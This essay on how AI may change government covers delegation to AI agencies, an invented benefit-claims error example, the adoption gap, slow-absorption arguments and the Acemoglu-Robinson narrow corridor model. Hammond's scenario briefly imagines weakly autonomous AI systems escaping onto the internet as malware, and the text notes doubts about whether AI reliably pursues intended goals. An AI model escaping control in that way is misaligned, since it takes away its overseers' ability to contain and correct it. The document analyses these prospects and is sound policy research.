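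That holds only if the AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, which Bullock and colleagues consider an unsolved problem. They warn that even if the systems are obedient, control will rest with the very few people who direct the AI unless the agency deliberately spreads it.

**Democratic input.** Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens' political preferences. They think it would be reasonable to let a twin stand in for a citizen who lacked time or knowledge, if it matched that person's interests in 99 percent of cases. Elected representatives might then mostly oversee the system. The evidence is still thin, since language models have given consistent results mainly in simulated elections with simple ballots. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people who hand over their political voice would lose the chance to take part in a shared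 undertaking, and more accurate twins wouldn't remove that worry.

### The adoption gap

Another argument for delegation is that refusing it could weaken a government. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, written for the research organization Forethought, Vaintrob (2025) argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI and may lose the ability to govern them. Companies adopt AI quickly because their competitors do. Agencies have few technical staff, slow procurement and old computer systems, and their employees gain little from a successful experiment but may suffer for a failed one.

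Vaintrob expects the gap to widen, since early users of AI earn money and experience that make the next step easier. The same delay also leaves an agency further behind when progress is faster. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and an agency is always two years behind the firms it regulates. When the firms are at 8, the agency is at 2. Two years later the firms are at 32 and the agency is at 8, so the difference has grown from 6 to 24, though the ratio is still four to one. How much worse this is for the agency depends on whether its inspectors need to match a firm's ability or only stay within some fraction of it.

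A government in this position might not understand what AI companies were doing, and would depend on them for advice about their own products. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes a similar shift, in which governing functions move to companies because they can readily deploy AI, while public institutions often lack the knowledge and resources. Vaintrob is more worried that AI will cause crises, such as international conflict or the release of uncontrollable systems, that develop faster than a government can respond without AI. Agencies need to build their capacity before such a crisis, because training staff and replacing old systems take time.

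Vaintrob warns that adopting AI slowly, though it looks cautious, could lead to two kinds of failure. The first is a collapse of state capacity, in which the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. As a precaution, she suggests building substitutes outside the federal government, such as independent auditors of AI and governance institutions in other countries. The second is rushed adoption, in which agencies respond to a crisis or a sudden change of priorities by automating in a hurry and skipping the testing. By then, AI systems would probably be more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and a few powerful suppliers might control the best ones.

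This argument supports giving agencies AI tools and expert staff more directly than it supports letting AI make decisions. A regulator could use AI to test a company's models and still leave every ruling to a person. The argument supports delegating decisions to AI only when they are too numerous or urgent for people to make in time. Vaintrob also weighs speed against its risks, warning that whoever controls the government's AI systems could use them to subvert democratic processes, and that agencies might become too dependent on AI companies to oversee them.

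### One million benefit claims

An example with invented numbers shows what an agency gains and risks when it delegates decisions in bulk. An agency receives one million benefit claims a year. Its officials get 6 percent wrong, with errors scattered at random. An AI system would get 3 percent wrong, but all its errors would have the same cause. It would take claimants' earnings from a tax database that lists a job as current until the employer reports that it has ended. Employers would report late for 40,000 claimants, and for 30,000 of them the old wages would be high enough for the system to wrongly refuse the claim.

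This example assumes that every error is a wrongful refusal and that one in ten of the people affected appeals. If an official made the error, a second official decides the appeal independently and has the same 6 percent chance of being wrong. If the system made the error, the reviewer sees the same wages in the same database.

| | Officials | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 60,000 | 30,000 |
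| Among the 40,000 with late employers | 2,400 | 30,000 |
| Among the other 960,000 | 57,600 | 0 |
| Appeals by people wrongly refused | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Refusals corrected on appeal | 5,640 | 0 |
| Refusals that remain wrong | 54,360 | 30,000 |

As advocates argue, the system still wrongly refuses fewer people overall. But for someone with a late employer, the chance of a wrongful refusal rises from 6 percent to 75 percent, and an appeal no longer helps. The error is also harder to notice. When officials make scattered mistakes, two people in the same situation get different answers, and one of them complains. The system gives both the same answer, so its decisions look consistent, and the fall in successful appeals looks like an improvement.

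The time needed to find the error depends on how independent the check is. Suppose officials used to spend two hours on each of one million claims a year. Having someone reread every file for an hour would use up half of the two million hours saved and miss the error, because the file itself contains the wrong wages. Phoning employers and asking for payslips would expose the error, but at four hours a claim it would take four million hours, twice what the officials spent deciding the claims.

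Checking a random sample takes much less time. Checking 5,000 claims this thoroughly takes 20,000 hours and finds about 150 wrongful refusals, all involving a job that had recently ended. The agency could then decide all 40,000 affected claims by hand in another 80,000 hours, for a total of 100,000 hours, or 5 percent of the time the officials needed. Checking the same sample of officials' decisions would find about 300 errors, but these have no common cause, so correcting them would leave 59,700 others.

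A shared error is therefore harder to discover but easier to correct, provided that the agency keeps paying for checks that don't rely on the system's own data. Checking a sample of decisions may be the only realistic method anyway, because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes, AI agents act too quickly and too often for any accountable official to review each act. Bovens and Zouridis also suggest public access to the system's decision rules and a hardship clause that lets people raise circumstances the system doesn't cover. Under such a clause, a claimant could send in a final payslip and have a person look at it.

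The example makes officials look better than they are in one respect, because real officials share training, manuals and prejudices, so some of their errors also have a common cause. But they differ in temperament, and a few would have phoned the employer. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems in public administration often behave like indifferent bureaucrats and can make an agency's moral dispositions too uniform. Bullock and colleagues add that if several agencies build on the same underlying model, its harmful decisions could spread across all of them.

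### What to delegate first and what to keep

Young and colleagues would start with high-volume tasks that need little discretion, because the savings on each case can repay the high cost of building the system. Ann Lewis, a more cautious supporter writing for the Niskanen Center, suggests using AI to clean data, summarize documents, track applications and answer customers' questions. The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) advises governments to balance high potential with manageable complexity.

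Vaintrob instead prioritizes the agencies whose failure would be most dangerous, including those that test AI systems, defend computer networks, control exports and manage the financial system. An agency could follow both recommendations by starting with low-risk tasks in a high-stakes office. But Lewis warns that AI achieves little if it speeds up only one step of a slow process. For example, the US government keeps paper retirement records underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. Software that extracts data from scanned files will barely shorten the wait if someone still has to fetch the paper.

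Advocates generally want to keep judgment and responsibility with people. The World Economic Forum (2026) proposes that AI do the transactional work and log every action, while people keep command of the ethics, the guardrails and the final results. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that governments delegate processes and concentrate on oversight and decisions. Bullock and colleagues expect people to keep handling in-person welfare assessments and sensitive diplomacy. Keeping command of the final results is difficult with a million claims, however, because examining each result would cancel much of the saving.

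Unfamiliar situations may also call for human judgment. Fagan and Levmore (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Rules, Standards, and Judicial Discretion*, argue that machine learning is less impressive when the past is unlike the future. This casts doubt on the hope that AI will help governments through unprecedented crises, although the newest general systems depend less on a close match with past cases than the models Fagan and Levmore had in mind.

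An agency need not choose between full delegation and none. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats an organization's decision as a weighted average:

$$u^{\text{final}} = \alpha\,u^{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{ref}}$$

Here $u^{\text{AI}}$ is the AI's recommendation, $u^{\text{ref}}$ is the recommendation from an established and independently tested method, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the AI, from 0 to 1. If the AI recommends a reserve of 80 million dollars for next year's claims, the established method gives 60 million, and $\alpha$ is 0.25, the agency sets aside 65 million. The agency raises $\alpha$ as tested evidence of the AI's reliability accumulates and lowers it when that evidence weakens, regardless of how confident the AI says it is.

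Dixon developed the model for firms and tested it on simulations and historical market data. Yes-or-no decisions on benefit claims cannot be averaged, so an agency would have to vary the share of claims that the system decides alone. Either way, the agency needs to keep some officials who can still do the job so that it can return to human decisions.

### Conditions that favour delegation

Cost pressure is the most obvious condition that favors handing government functions to AI. Ilves and colleagues note that poorer countries have to do more with less. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) points out that AI agents that deal with government on people's behalf could also greatly increase demand for public services. If such agents raised the number of claims from one million to three million, and officials spent two hours on each, the work would grow from two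 million hours to six million. An agency might then automate because it could not hire enough people.

Competition between states also pushes governments to adopt AI. Ilves and colleagues expect governments that move faster to create opportunities for growth and exports. Vaintrob warns that other countries may treat American adoption as a threat and speed up their own until the race becomes reckless.

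How easily a government function can be automated also depends on the law and the organization. Bovens and Zouridis found that automation suits centralized agencies that handle many similar cases under laws in "if this, then that" form. It is much harder where a law only lists interests for an official to weigh. Computers also tend to lead managers to standardize work, which makes it easier to automate. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared health insurance auditing with policing and concluded that AI may speed the move to system-level bureaucracy even in organizations that had resisted it.

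Delegating decisions to AI is easiest to defend where outcomes are measurable and checking a decision costs much less than making it. A tax office, for example, can compare a refund with an employer's records on the same day. But an agency that places a child in foster care never learns how that child would have done at home, so it can't easily tell whether an AI system decides better than the social workers did. Even where checks are inexpensive, an agency that bought AI to save money will be tempted to cut back on them.

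## The case that AI will be absorbed slowly, like earlier technologies of administration

Governments have adopted punch cards, statistics and computers and remained recognizable as governments. People who expect slow absorption think the same will happen with AI. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi argue that AI won't remove the problems that bureaucracies exist to manage. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI may take decades to change how organizations work.

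### AI as a social technology

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) classify AI, along with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganizing relationships among people. A large language model, the kind of AI that produces text and computer code, connects its user with the many people whose writing it was trained on, much as a market connects a shopper with farmers she will never meet. Each of these systems simplifies information, which lets it handle more than any person could.

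Such a simplification is called a coarse-graining, and it is meant to keep the important features of something complex and discard the rest. A price is one example. A baker who sees that flour costs a tenth more can bake fewer loaves without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a strike. But the price also leaves out the harm to people downstream when fertilizer runs off the wheat fields into a river.

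Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, introduces Farrell's idea by comparing it to a compressed photograph, which is still recognizable after losing much of its detail. A census category also loses detail. Suppose a census allows one occupation per person and records a woman who farms in summer and drives a taxi in winter as a farmer. If a ministry uses the totals to decide where to offer drivers sickness insurance, her district may appear to have no drivers, and she goes without.

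Farrell and Shalizi's best example of who gains from the lost detail is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago, which they take from the historian William Cronon. Grades let buyers trade wheat without inspecting it, which helped all honest traders. They also helped the owners of grain elevators, who could mix good wheat with poor. In an invented example, wheat that scores 80 or more out of 100 is first grade and sells for $1.00 a bushel, and wheat that scores 60 to 79 is second grade and sells for $0.90. An elevator buys 1,000 bushels scoring 90 from one farmer and 1,000 scoring 70 from another, for $1,900 in all. The mixture scores 80, so the elevator sells all of it as first grade for $2,000. The extra $100 comes from detail that the grades omit, and neither farmer gets any of it. Farmers at the time felt robbed, but they had trouble explaining how a technical-looking system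 did this.

A machine that priced every bushel by its exact score would end this trick, but someone would still have to decide whether the score should reward weight, dryness or protein, and each choice would favour some farms over others. AI models, like censuses and prices, are simplified summaries that leave out detail. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI models to leave out different information than censuses or prices do, and so to produce different winners and losers.

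### What better computation leaves unsolved

Farrell and Shalizi build on the work of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who worked in political science, economics and computer science. Simon's theory of bounded rationality holds that people can't process enough information to find the best course in a complex world, so they "satisfice", or settle for something good enough. For example, an official looking for a clinic site stops when she finds one that is affordable and near a bus route, rather than comparing every plot in the county. Organizations extend what people can do by dividing up the work and directing each person's attention to a part of it. In a passage that Farrell (2025) quotes in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Simon calls hierarchies, like markets, "vast distributed computers".

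One argument for delegation draws on that theory. If bureaucracies exist because people can't process enough information, machines that can should make most of the bureaucracy unnecessary. Bullock and colleagues reason partly along these lines when they imagine an agency as one large AI system. Farrell and Shalizi reply that limited capacity is only part of Simon's account. Agencies also pursue conflicting goals that can't be measured on a common scale.

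One of Simon's cases was the Work Projects Administration, the New Deal jobs programme, which had to help the unemployed immediately and also stimulate the wider economy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it can afford one of two plans. The first employs 50,000 people this winter and leads to 10,000 lasting jobs. The second employs 20,000 this winter and leads to 25,000 lasting jobs. If $w$ is the weight on jobs this winter, from 0 to 1, the first plan is better when

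$$50w + 10(1-w) > 20w + 25(1-w)$$

which is true when $w$ is above one third. A better computer could forecast the four job totals more accurately, and that might move the threshold. It couldn't discover the correct $w$, because a family without food and a senator worried about next year's economy want different values, and neither has made a mistake in arithmetic.

Congress could write a value of $w$ into the statute, but local offices would still have to choose between hiring the neediest applicants and hiring those who would finish a road soonest. Simon thought officials at every level keep revising both their goals and their methods as such choices come up. The political scientist Charles Lindblom added in 1965 that central orders may account for only a small part of the coordination in government, and that much of the rest comes from offices adjusting to one another.

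People with their own interests will also adjust to the AI. China's central government has judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and some of them responded by manipulating the statistics. If their superiors start relying on AI-written assessments, Farrell and Shalizi expect the same officials to manipulate the documents that the AI reads. Even useful applications can worsen rivalries. The American armed services use such different terminology that the Department of Defense runs a programme to standardize it, and language models are very good at translating between jargons. But if the Navy understands an Air Force proposal better, it can also argue more effectively to its allies in Congress that the proposal is a waste of money.

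These arguments are persuasive against the idea that a neutral machine could take the politics out of administration, but they are weaker as reasons to expect slow change. A president could let an AI system pick a value of $w$ even though no value is objectively right, and AI agents could in principle bargain with each other as departments do now. The conflict would remain, but officials might no longer be the ones who settle it. Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future, and offer only a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either critics or enthusiasts expect.

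### Why capability takes so long to spread

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity was, with most of its economic and social effects arriving over decades. They call this their median outcome. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, so the label is partly a recommendation.

Their forecast depends on separating four things that people tend to confuse when they discuss AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is one person's or organization's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society, often with changes to jobs, norms and laws. For example, a laboratory trains a model, a company uses it to build a tool for handling benefits claims, and one benefits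 office starts using the tool. Diffusion would take much longer, because other offices would have to adopt the tool, managers would have to redesign caseworkers' jobs, and a legislature might have to change the rules on appeals.

AI spreads most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions of their behaviour or outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complicated models fail in ways that testers miss. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The model's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so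 in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Developers also can't rely on rapid trial and error where mistakes hurt people. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning had to be safe enough for public roads. A benefits agency faces a similar constraint, since it can't wrongly refuse thousands of claims so that a system can learn from the errors. Much of what its staff know is unwritten, too, so a system that works in one office may need retraining for the next.

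The organization then has to change to suit the technology. Factories gained little from electric power for almost forty years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. Some organizations take even longer. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Farrell gives a political reason for such delays: new technology requires large social changes, and people fight over which changes to make and who will benefit. The economic and political losers Acemoglu describes would be among those fighting.

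The guide also warns that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but many of them may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are now old, but the distinction still matters, including for surveys that count how many government agencies "use AI".

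### How the case stands in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will diffuse slowly no matter how fast its methods improve, so rapid progress alone can't refute them. But that progress has made several of their supporting claims out of date, along with some of Farrell and Shalizi's. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI systems have proved major theorems that had been open for decades.

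In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but apparently modest. That is no longer true, now that AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Their later writing reflects the change. In May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues discussed an operating system that Google's agents had reportedly built for $916. They criticized Google for releasing neither the code nor the instructions behind it, but still counted the experiment as part of mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

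Farrell and Shalizi, also writing in May 2026, cited research suggesting that language models become incoherent as they reason for longer, and that making them larger won't readily fix this. Models' success at day-long tasks and long proofs makes that hard to defend as a general limit. The proofs also count against their claim that models trained for good average performance do worse with anything genuinely new, since proving an open theorem takes new reasoning. The claim may still hold where answers are hard to check. A mathematician can run a proof through a checker, but a benefits agency has no equivalent test for its decision on a claimant whose circumstances its forms don't cover. Its AI system may wrongly refuse her claim without indicating any doubt.

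The claim that has held up worst is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In September 2025 the guide said the field was nowhere close to this, and admitted in a footnote that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference to take the possibility seriously. *What will be left for us to work on?* presented the framework as correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. He still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

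According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Today's agents arguably come close for work done on a computer, but he has kept his view, which he explained in October 2026 on Klein's podcast episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

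The claims about institutions have held up better because most of them never depended on AI models being weak. An AI system can prove a theorem without anyone's consent, but a government that wants to change who receives a disability benefit needs a statute, a budget and courts that accept the result. People who would lose money can oppose each of these. Being able to do advanced mathematics does not make $w$ easier to choose, and provincial officials have as much reason as before to mislead whoever grades them.

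Other claims fall somewhere in between. Validation takes less time if AI can design and run the tests, and AI agents could interview staff and write down much of what an office knows. Reliability, or how consistently a system performs, might also catch up with accuracy. A paper Kapoor and Narayanan helped write proposes measuring the two separately because reliability has lagged, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). Their confidence that people can control advanced AI also rests partly on a prediction that it won't become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The case for slow absorption therefore gives good reason to expect institutions to resist and reshape AI, but weaker reason to expect the delay to last decades.

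### Fast change outside slow institutions

Slow adoption inside government does not slow adoption elsewhere. Suppose a tax agency receives 500,000 complicated returns a year and can examine 100,000, or one in five. While it spends eight years choosing and testing an AI system, tax advisers use AI to produce complicated returns cheaply, and the number filed rises to 2 million a year. The agency now checks one in twenty. Nobody has amended the tax code or reorganized the agency, but rich taxpayers face much weaker enforcement.

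Criminals and hostile states can move faster still. In another post from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm without going through slow organizational adoption. They say their forecast about jobs depends on slow diffusion, while their view of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The best evidence for slow absorption is about hospitals, factories and offices, so it gives little reassurance about attacks on a government's computer networks. Their 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, where rivalry between states might push governments to adopt AI quickly even if their civilian agencies don't.

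Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single control point such as a ban on releasing certain models. They prefer this to "extraordinary" interventions that restrict companies in advance or bypass the normal policymaking process. But resilience requires governments to get better at normal policymaking, and they name the sclerosis of the US federal government as an obstacle. If it doesn't improve, they expect policymakers to be forced into harsher, less effective measures. Vaintrob gives a similar warning about rushed adoption, though she concludes that agencies should adopt AI faster. Government slowness, which makes gradual absorption likely in normal times, could therefore lead to abrupt change in an emergency.

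A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, raises the related objection that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Twenty years of little change in the tax office would be good evidence for slow absorption, but three or four would not, because both sides would expect little change that early.

### Conditions that favour slow absorption

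Slow absorption needs time, and informed people disagree sharply about how much time is left. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Even Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would give governments about fourteen years, far less time than factories took to make good use of electricity.

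People also adopt AI more carefully when they face consequences for its mistakes. Doctors use AI to transcribe notes and sometimes for a second opinion, but malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage them from letting it make the diagnosis. An agency that faces no consequences for a wrongful refusal has less reason to be careful, unless courts or legislators impose them.

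Political leaders have to tolerate the slowness too, and they may not if they believe AI will soon make officials unnecessary. *AI as Social Technology* recounts that soon after Donald Trump won a second term, one of its authors asked a person close to the Department of Government Efficiency whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person said it wouldn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. A forecast like that can end slow absorption even if it is wrong, because the experts leave before anything can replace them.

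Finally, institutions can shape AI only if people can explain how it affects them. The Chicago farmers at least knew that the grades existed and could argue about the boundaries between them. The categories inside a language model may not correspond to any human concept. Farrell and Shalizi expect some citizens to know they are losing out without being able to explain how, and a legislature would struggle to turn such a complaint into a rule.

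## The case that the balance between state and society will shift to a new equilibrium

Adaptation, delegation and slow absorption could each leave citizens with about as much power over their government as they have now. Some writers expect AI to change how much power citizens have. They think free societies depend on a rough balance of power between the state and society, and that AI could upset this balance even if election laws and bills of rights stayed in force.

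The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the range in which this balance holds the narrow corridor. Inside it, the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside it lie the despotic Leviathan, a state that dominates society, on one side and the absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order or provide services, on the other. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lecture 6*, calls the state inside the corridor a shackled Leviathan and argues that it needs a strong society rather than a strong leader. State and society have to keep competing with each other, and both become more capable as they do.

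### The model behind the corridor

*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models this race mathematically. The two players are an elite that runs the state and a society made up of everyone else. The state's strength $s$ consists of things like soldiers, tax collectors and records. Society's strength $x$ is its ability to organize, for example through local associations or shared norms. Both strengths range from 0 to 1 and decay at a rate $\delta$ unless the players keep investing in them.

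The players compete for the country's income. If they fight, the elite wins with probability $H(s-x)$, which depends on its lead in strength. The density, $h$, measures how much a little extra strength improves a side's chances. It is highest when the two sides are level and falls as either pulls ahead, much as a day of canvassing matters more in a close election than in a landslide. Strength is also harder to build below a threshold $\gamma$. A country's first tax office, for instance, has to train staff and compile registers before it collects much.

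In the simplest version, each generation thinks only of its own lifetime and invests until more strength would cost more than it is worth. The two strengths then change over time as follows:

$$\dot{x}=\max\{(c_x')^{-1}(h(x-s)-\max\{\gamma_x-x,\,0\}),\,0\}-\delta$$

$$\dot{s}=\max\{(c_s')^{-1}(h(s-x)-\max\{\gamma_s-s,\,0\}),\,0\}-\delta$$

Here $c'$ is the marginal cost of investing, and its inverse converts the benefit of extra strength into an amount of investment. The inner "max" term is the extra cost below the threshold, and $\delta$ is the decay.

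This system has three stable steady states. In the inclusive one, both state and society reach full strength. In the despotic one, society's strength is zero and the state's is between its threshold and 1. In the weak one, which corresponds to the absent Leviathan, the state's strength is zero and society's is between its threshold and 1.

Acemoglu and Robinson also ran a simulation, whose settings can be used to calculate the effects of a shock. Decay is 0.1, the thresholds are 0.35 for society and 0.4 for the state, and above those thresholds society invests $h/6.5$ and the state $h/6$. The starting points and shocks in this table are invented.

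| Start (society, state) | Shock | Just after (society, state) | Long run (society, state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | None | 0.4, 0.4 | 1, 1 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | State gains 0.5 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0, 0.44 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | Society gains 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.40, 0 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | Both gain 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1, 1 |
| 0.8, 0.1 | State gains 0.5 | 0.8, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

When society and the state both start at 0.4, $h$ is 1. Society invests 0.154 and the state invests 0.167, both more than the 0.1 that each loses to decay, so both grow until they reach 1.

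Suppose a new surveillance system adds 0.5 to the state's strength and nothing to society's. The gap between them is now 0.5, and $h$ falls to 0.5. Society invests only 0.077 and the state 0.083, so both weaken, society slightly faster. Once society drops below its threshold, rebuilding becomes harder and society's strength falls to zero. With no rival left, the state settles at 0.44. It is barely stronger than it was before the surveillance system, and less than half as strong as it would have become without it.

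If a new tool for secure organizing adds 0.5 to society's strength instead, the state declines to zero. Society then falls back to 0.40, because it no longer has a state to compete with.

The effect of a shock depends on where a country starts. If society's strength is 0.8 and the state's is 0.1, the state would normally disappear, but adding 0.5 to the state's strength brings it close enough to compete, and both then grow to full strength. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) uses war as a historical example. The Habsburg threat led self-governing Swiss cantons to unite, while Prussia's rulers broke the power of the assemblies that approved taxes in order to fund an army. In Montenegro, the clans fought the Ottomans for generations and still refused to accept a central government.

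Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that Switzerland collected about 10 percent of national income in tax in 1860 and Prussia 5 percent, which fits the prediction that despotic states end up with less capacity. The Swiss figure is uncertain because they found no historical totals for cantonal taxes and relied partly on how local and federal taxes have compared since 1965.

The three outcomes also require both sides to be short-sighted. If both are patient enough, only the inclusive state survives, because a dominated society would accept a difficult period of organizing in return for a lasting share of power. In the simulation, the short-sighted results hold when the discount rate is above 60, so a generation lasts less than a sixtieth of a time unit on average, or less than two months even if a time unit is ten years. Real elites and citizens look further ahead, so the model is better evidence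 that an imbalance can reinforce itself than that it must. Patience has the opposite effect in Acemoglu's model of blocked reform, where far-sighted rulers had more reason to resist a new technology.

### Cheap monitoring and the despotic Leviathan

Bullock and colleagues argue that AI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. The push towards despotism comes mainly from cheaper monitoring. They use James Scott's concept of legibility, which is how easily a state can see and measure what happens in society. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, so they keep birth registers and require companies to file accounts. Today, police mostly look through camera footage after someone reports a crime. AI could monitor every camera continuously and combine the footage with other data to track individuals and predict what they will do.

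This could lead to perfect enforcement, in which the state detects and punishes every breach of a rule, however small. Many laws work tolerably only because officials overlook most breaches. For example, American drivers often roll through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal, but police rarely act on it. When Tesla's self-driving software did the same, the federal road safety agency could see every instance, and the company had to recall the software in 2022.

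Suppose a driver rolls through 300 empty junctions a year without stopping, police catch one in a hundred cases, and the fine is $100. The driver pays about $300 a year. If cameras catch every case, the driver owes $30,000 under the same law, and the legislature would have to cut the fine to $1 to keep the burden the same. Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit, because automated enforcement would expose badly written laws and create pressure to reform them. But until a legislature reformed those laws, officials could use the excessive penalties against almost anyone they chose. Perfect enforcement could also keep outdated laws in place, because people could no longer show lawmakers that a law was outdated by ignoring it.

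### Better private tools and the absent Leviathan

The same technology could make society harder for the state to see. Bullock and colleagues expect people to use AI to design intricate financial structures, create synthetic identities and hide their communications. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than any government agency could follow. The move from cash to electronic payments helped India suppress black markets, but it also gave money launderers new options through cryptocurrencies. Bullock and colleagues call this kind of contest a "legibility arms race".

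Private organizations might also become better than the state at getting things done. A company or movement could coordinate thousands of AI agents while a ministry was still going through procurement. If citizens then found that the government could not protect them or keep up with the people it was supposed to regulate, it would lose legitimacy as well as capacity.

Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, had already described how this might happen in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). His scenario assumes that the US government hardly reforms itself while AI keeps improving. The government then breaks up or retreats to a few core functions, and private organizations provide the rest. Hammond compares this future to airports, small surveillance states that people enter voluntarily. He also cites ride-sharing in New York, where the taxi share of trips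 fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and much of the practical regulation of drivers passed from a public commission to the platforms' rating systems.

In Hammond's scenario, most online content becomes synthetic between 2024 and 2027, news media and Hollywood fight AI companies, and businesses automate office work. Some weakly autonomous AI systems also escape onto the internet as malware. From 2028 to 2031, AI matches people on most tasks and many office jobs disappear. By 2035, agencies can no longer track the economy, the tax office audits very few returns, and companies and citizens take their disputes to private AI arbitrators because the courts are overloaded. In the late 2030s, neighbourhoods run their own surveillance networks. After 2040, many cities become company towns, and the United States would count as a failed state if not for a scattering of small,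 well-run jurisdictions.

By late 2026, Hammond's forecasts about technology had held up fairly well. The media fight began as he expected, with authors and news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, an early case of the automation he expected in businesses generally. In mathematics, AI is ahead of his schedule, since he expected science to be only beginning to speed up by 2027.

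Hammond's expectation that the largest models will be easy to control by about 2030 is less certain. In 2025, Bullock, Hammond and their colleagues wrote that researchers were still debating how to make advanced AI systems pursue goals that serve people.

Most of the forecasts about institutions are for the 2030s, so they are still untested. The US government has already given up some of its capacity, but it did so because the White House chose to cut staff and close agencies, not because citizens moved to private providers. Hammond's scenario also depends on its starting assumption, so it would not apply to a government that reformed its procurement and hired technical staff in the next few years.

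### A state that no longer needs its people

In Hammond's scenario, the state loses its functions to others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers a state that keeps its functions but stops needing its citizens. It argues that states serve people both because people control them deliberately, for example by voting, and because states depend on people to do the work. This dependence is easy to overlook because no state has ever existed without it.

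Governments depend on their citizens most clearly for taxes. Most governments get most of their revenue by taxing what citizens earn, so they gain from having educated, healthy and productive citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow a ruler, so even a dictator cannot treat soldiers' families too badly. Officials in every ministry interpret the rules and can soften or resist them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence explains much of public schooling and the spread of political rights, though how well the history of industrialization supports that is a separate question.

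AI could weaken the state's dependence on its citizens. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from the companies that owned them. Automated forces would not refuse to fire on a crowd, and a state that could predict a protest might prevent it. This could all happen without a plot by AI systems or politicians. A ministry might automate to save money, and an army might automate because a rival has. Each decision can make sense to the people who make it, even though together these decisions remove the state's reasons to listen to its citizens.

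In Acemoglu and Robinson's simulation, this would be more like making it permanently harder for society to organize than giving the state a single boost. Strikes, for example, achieve less when machines can replace the strikers. A coefficient, set at 3.25, determines how hard it is for society to invest in its strength. If it rose above 5, society would lose strength even when it was as strong as the state. Its strength would then fall to zero from any starting point, closing the corridor and leaving despotism as the only stable outcome.

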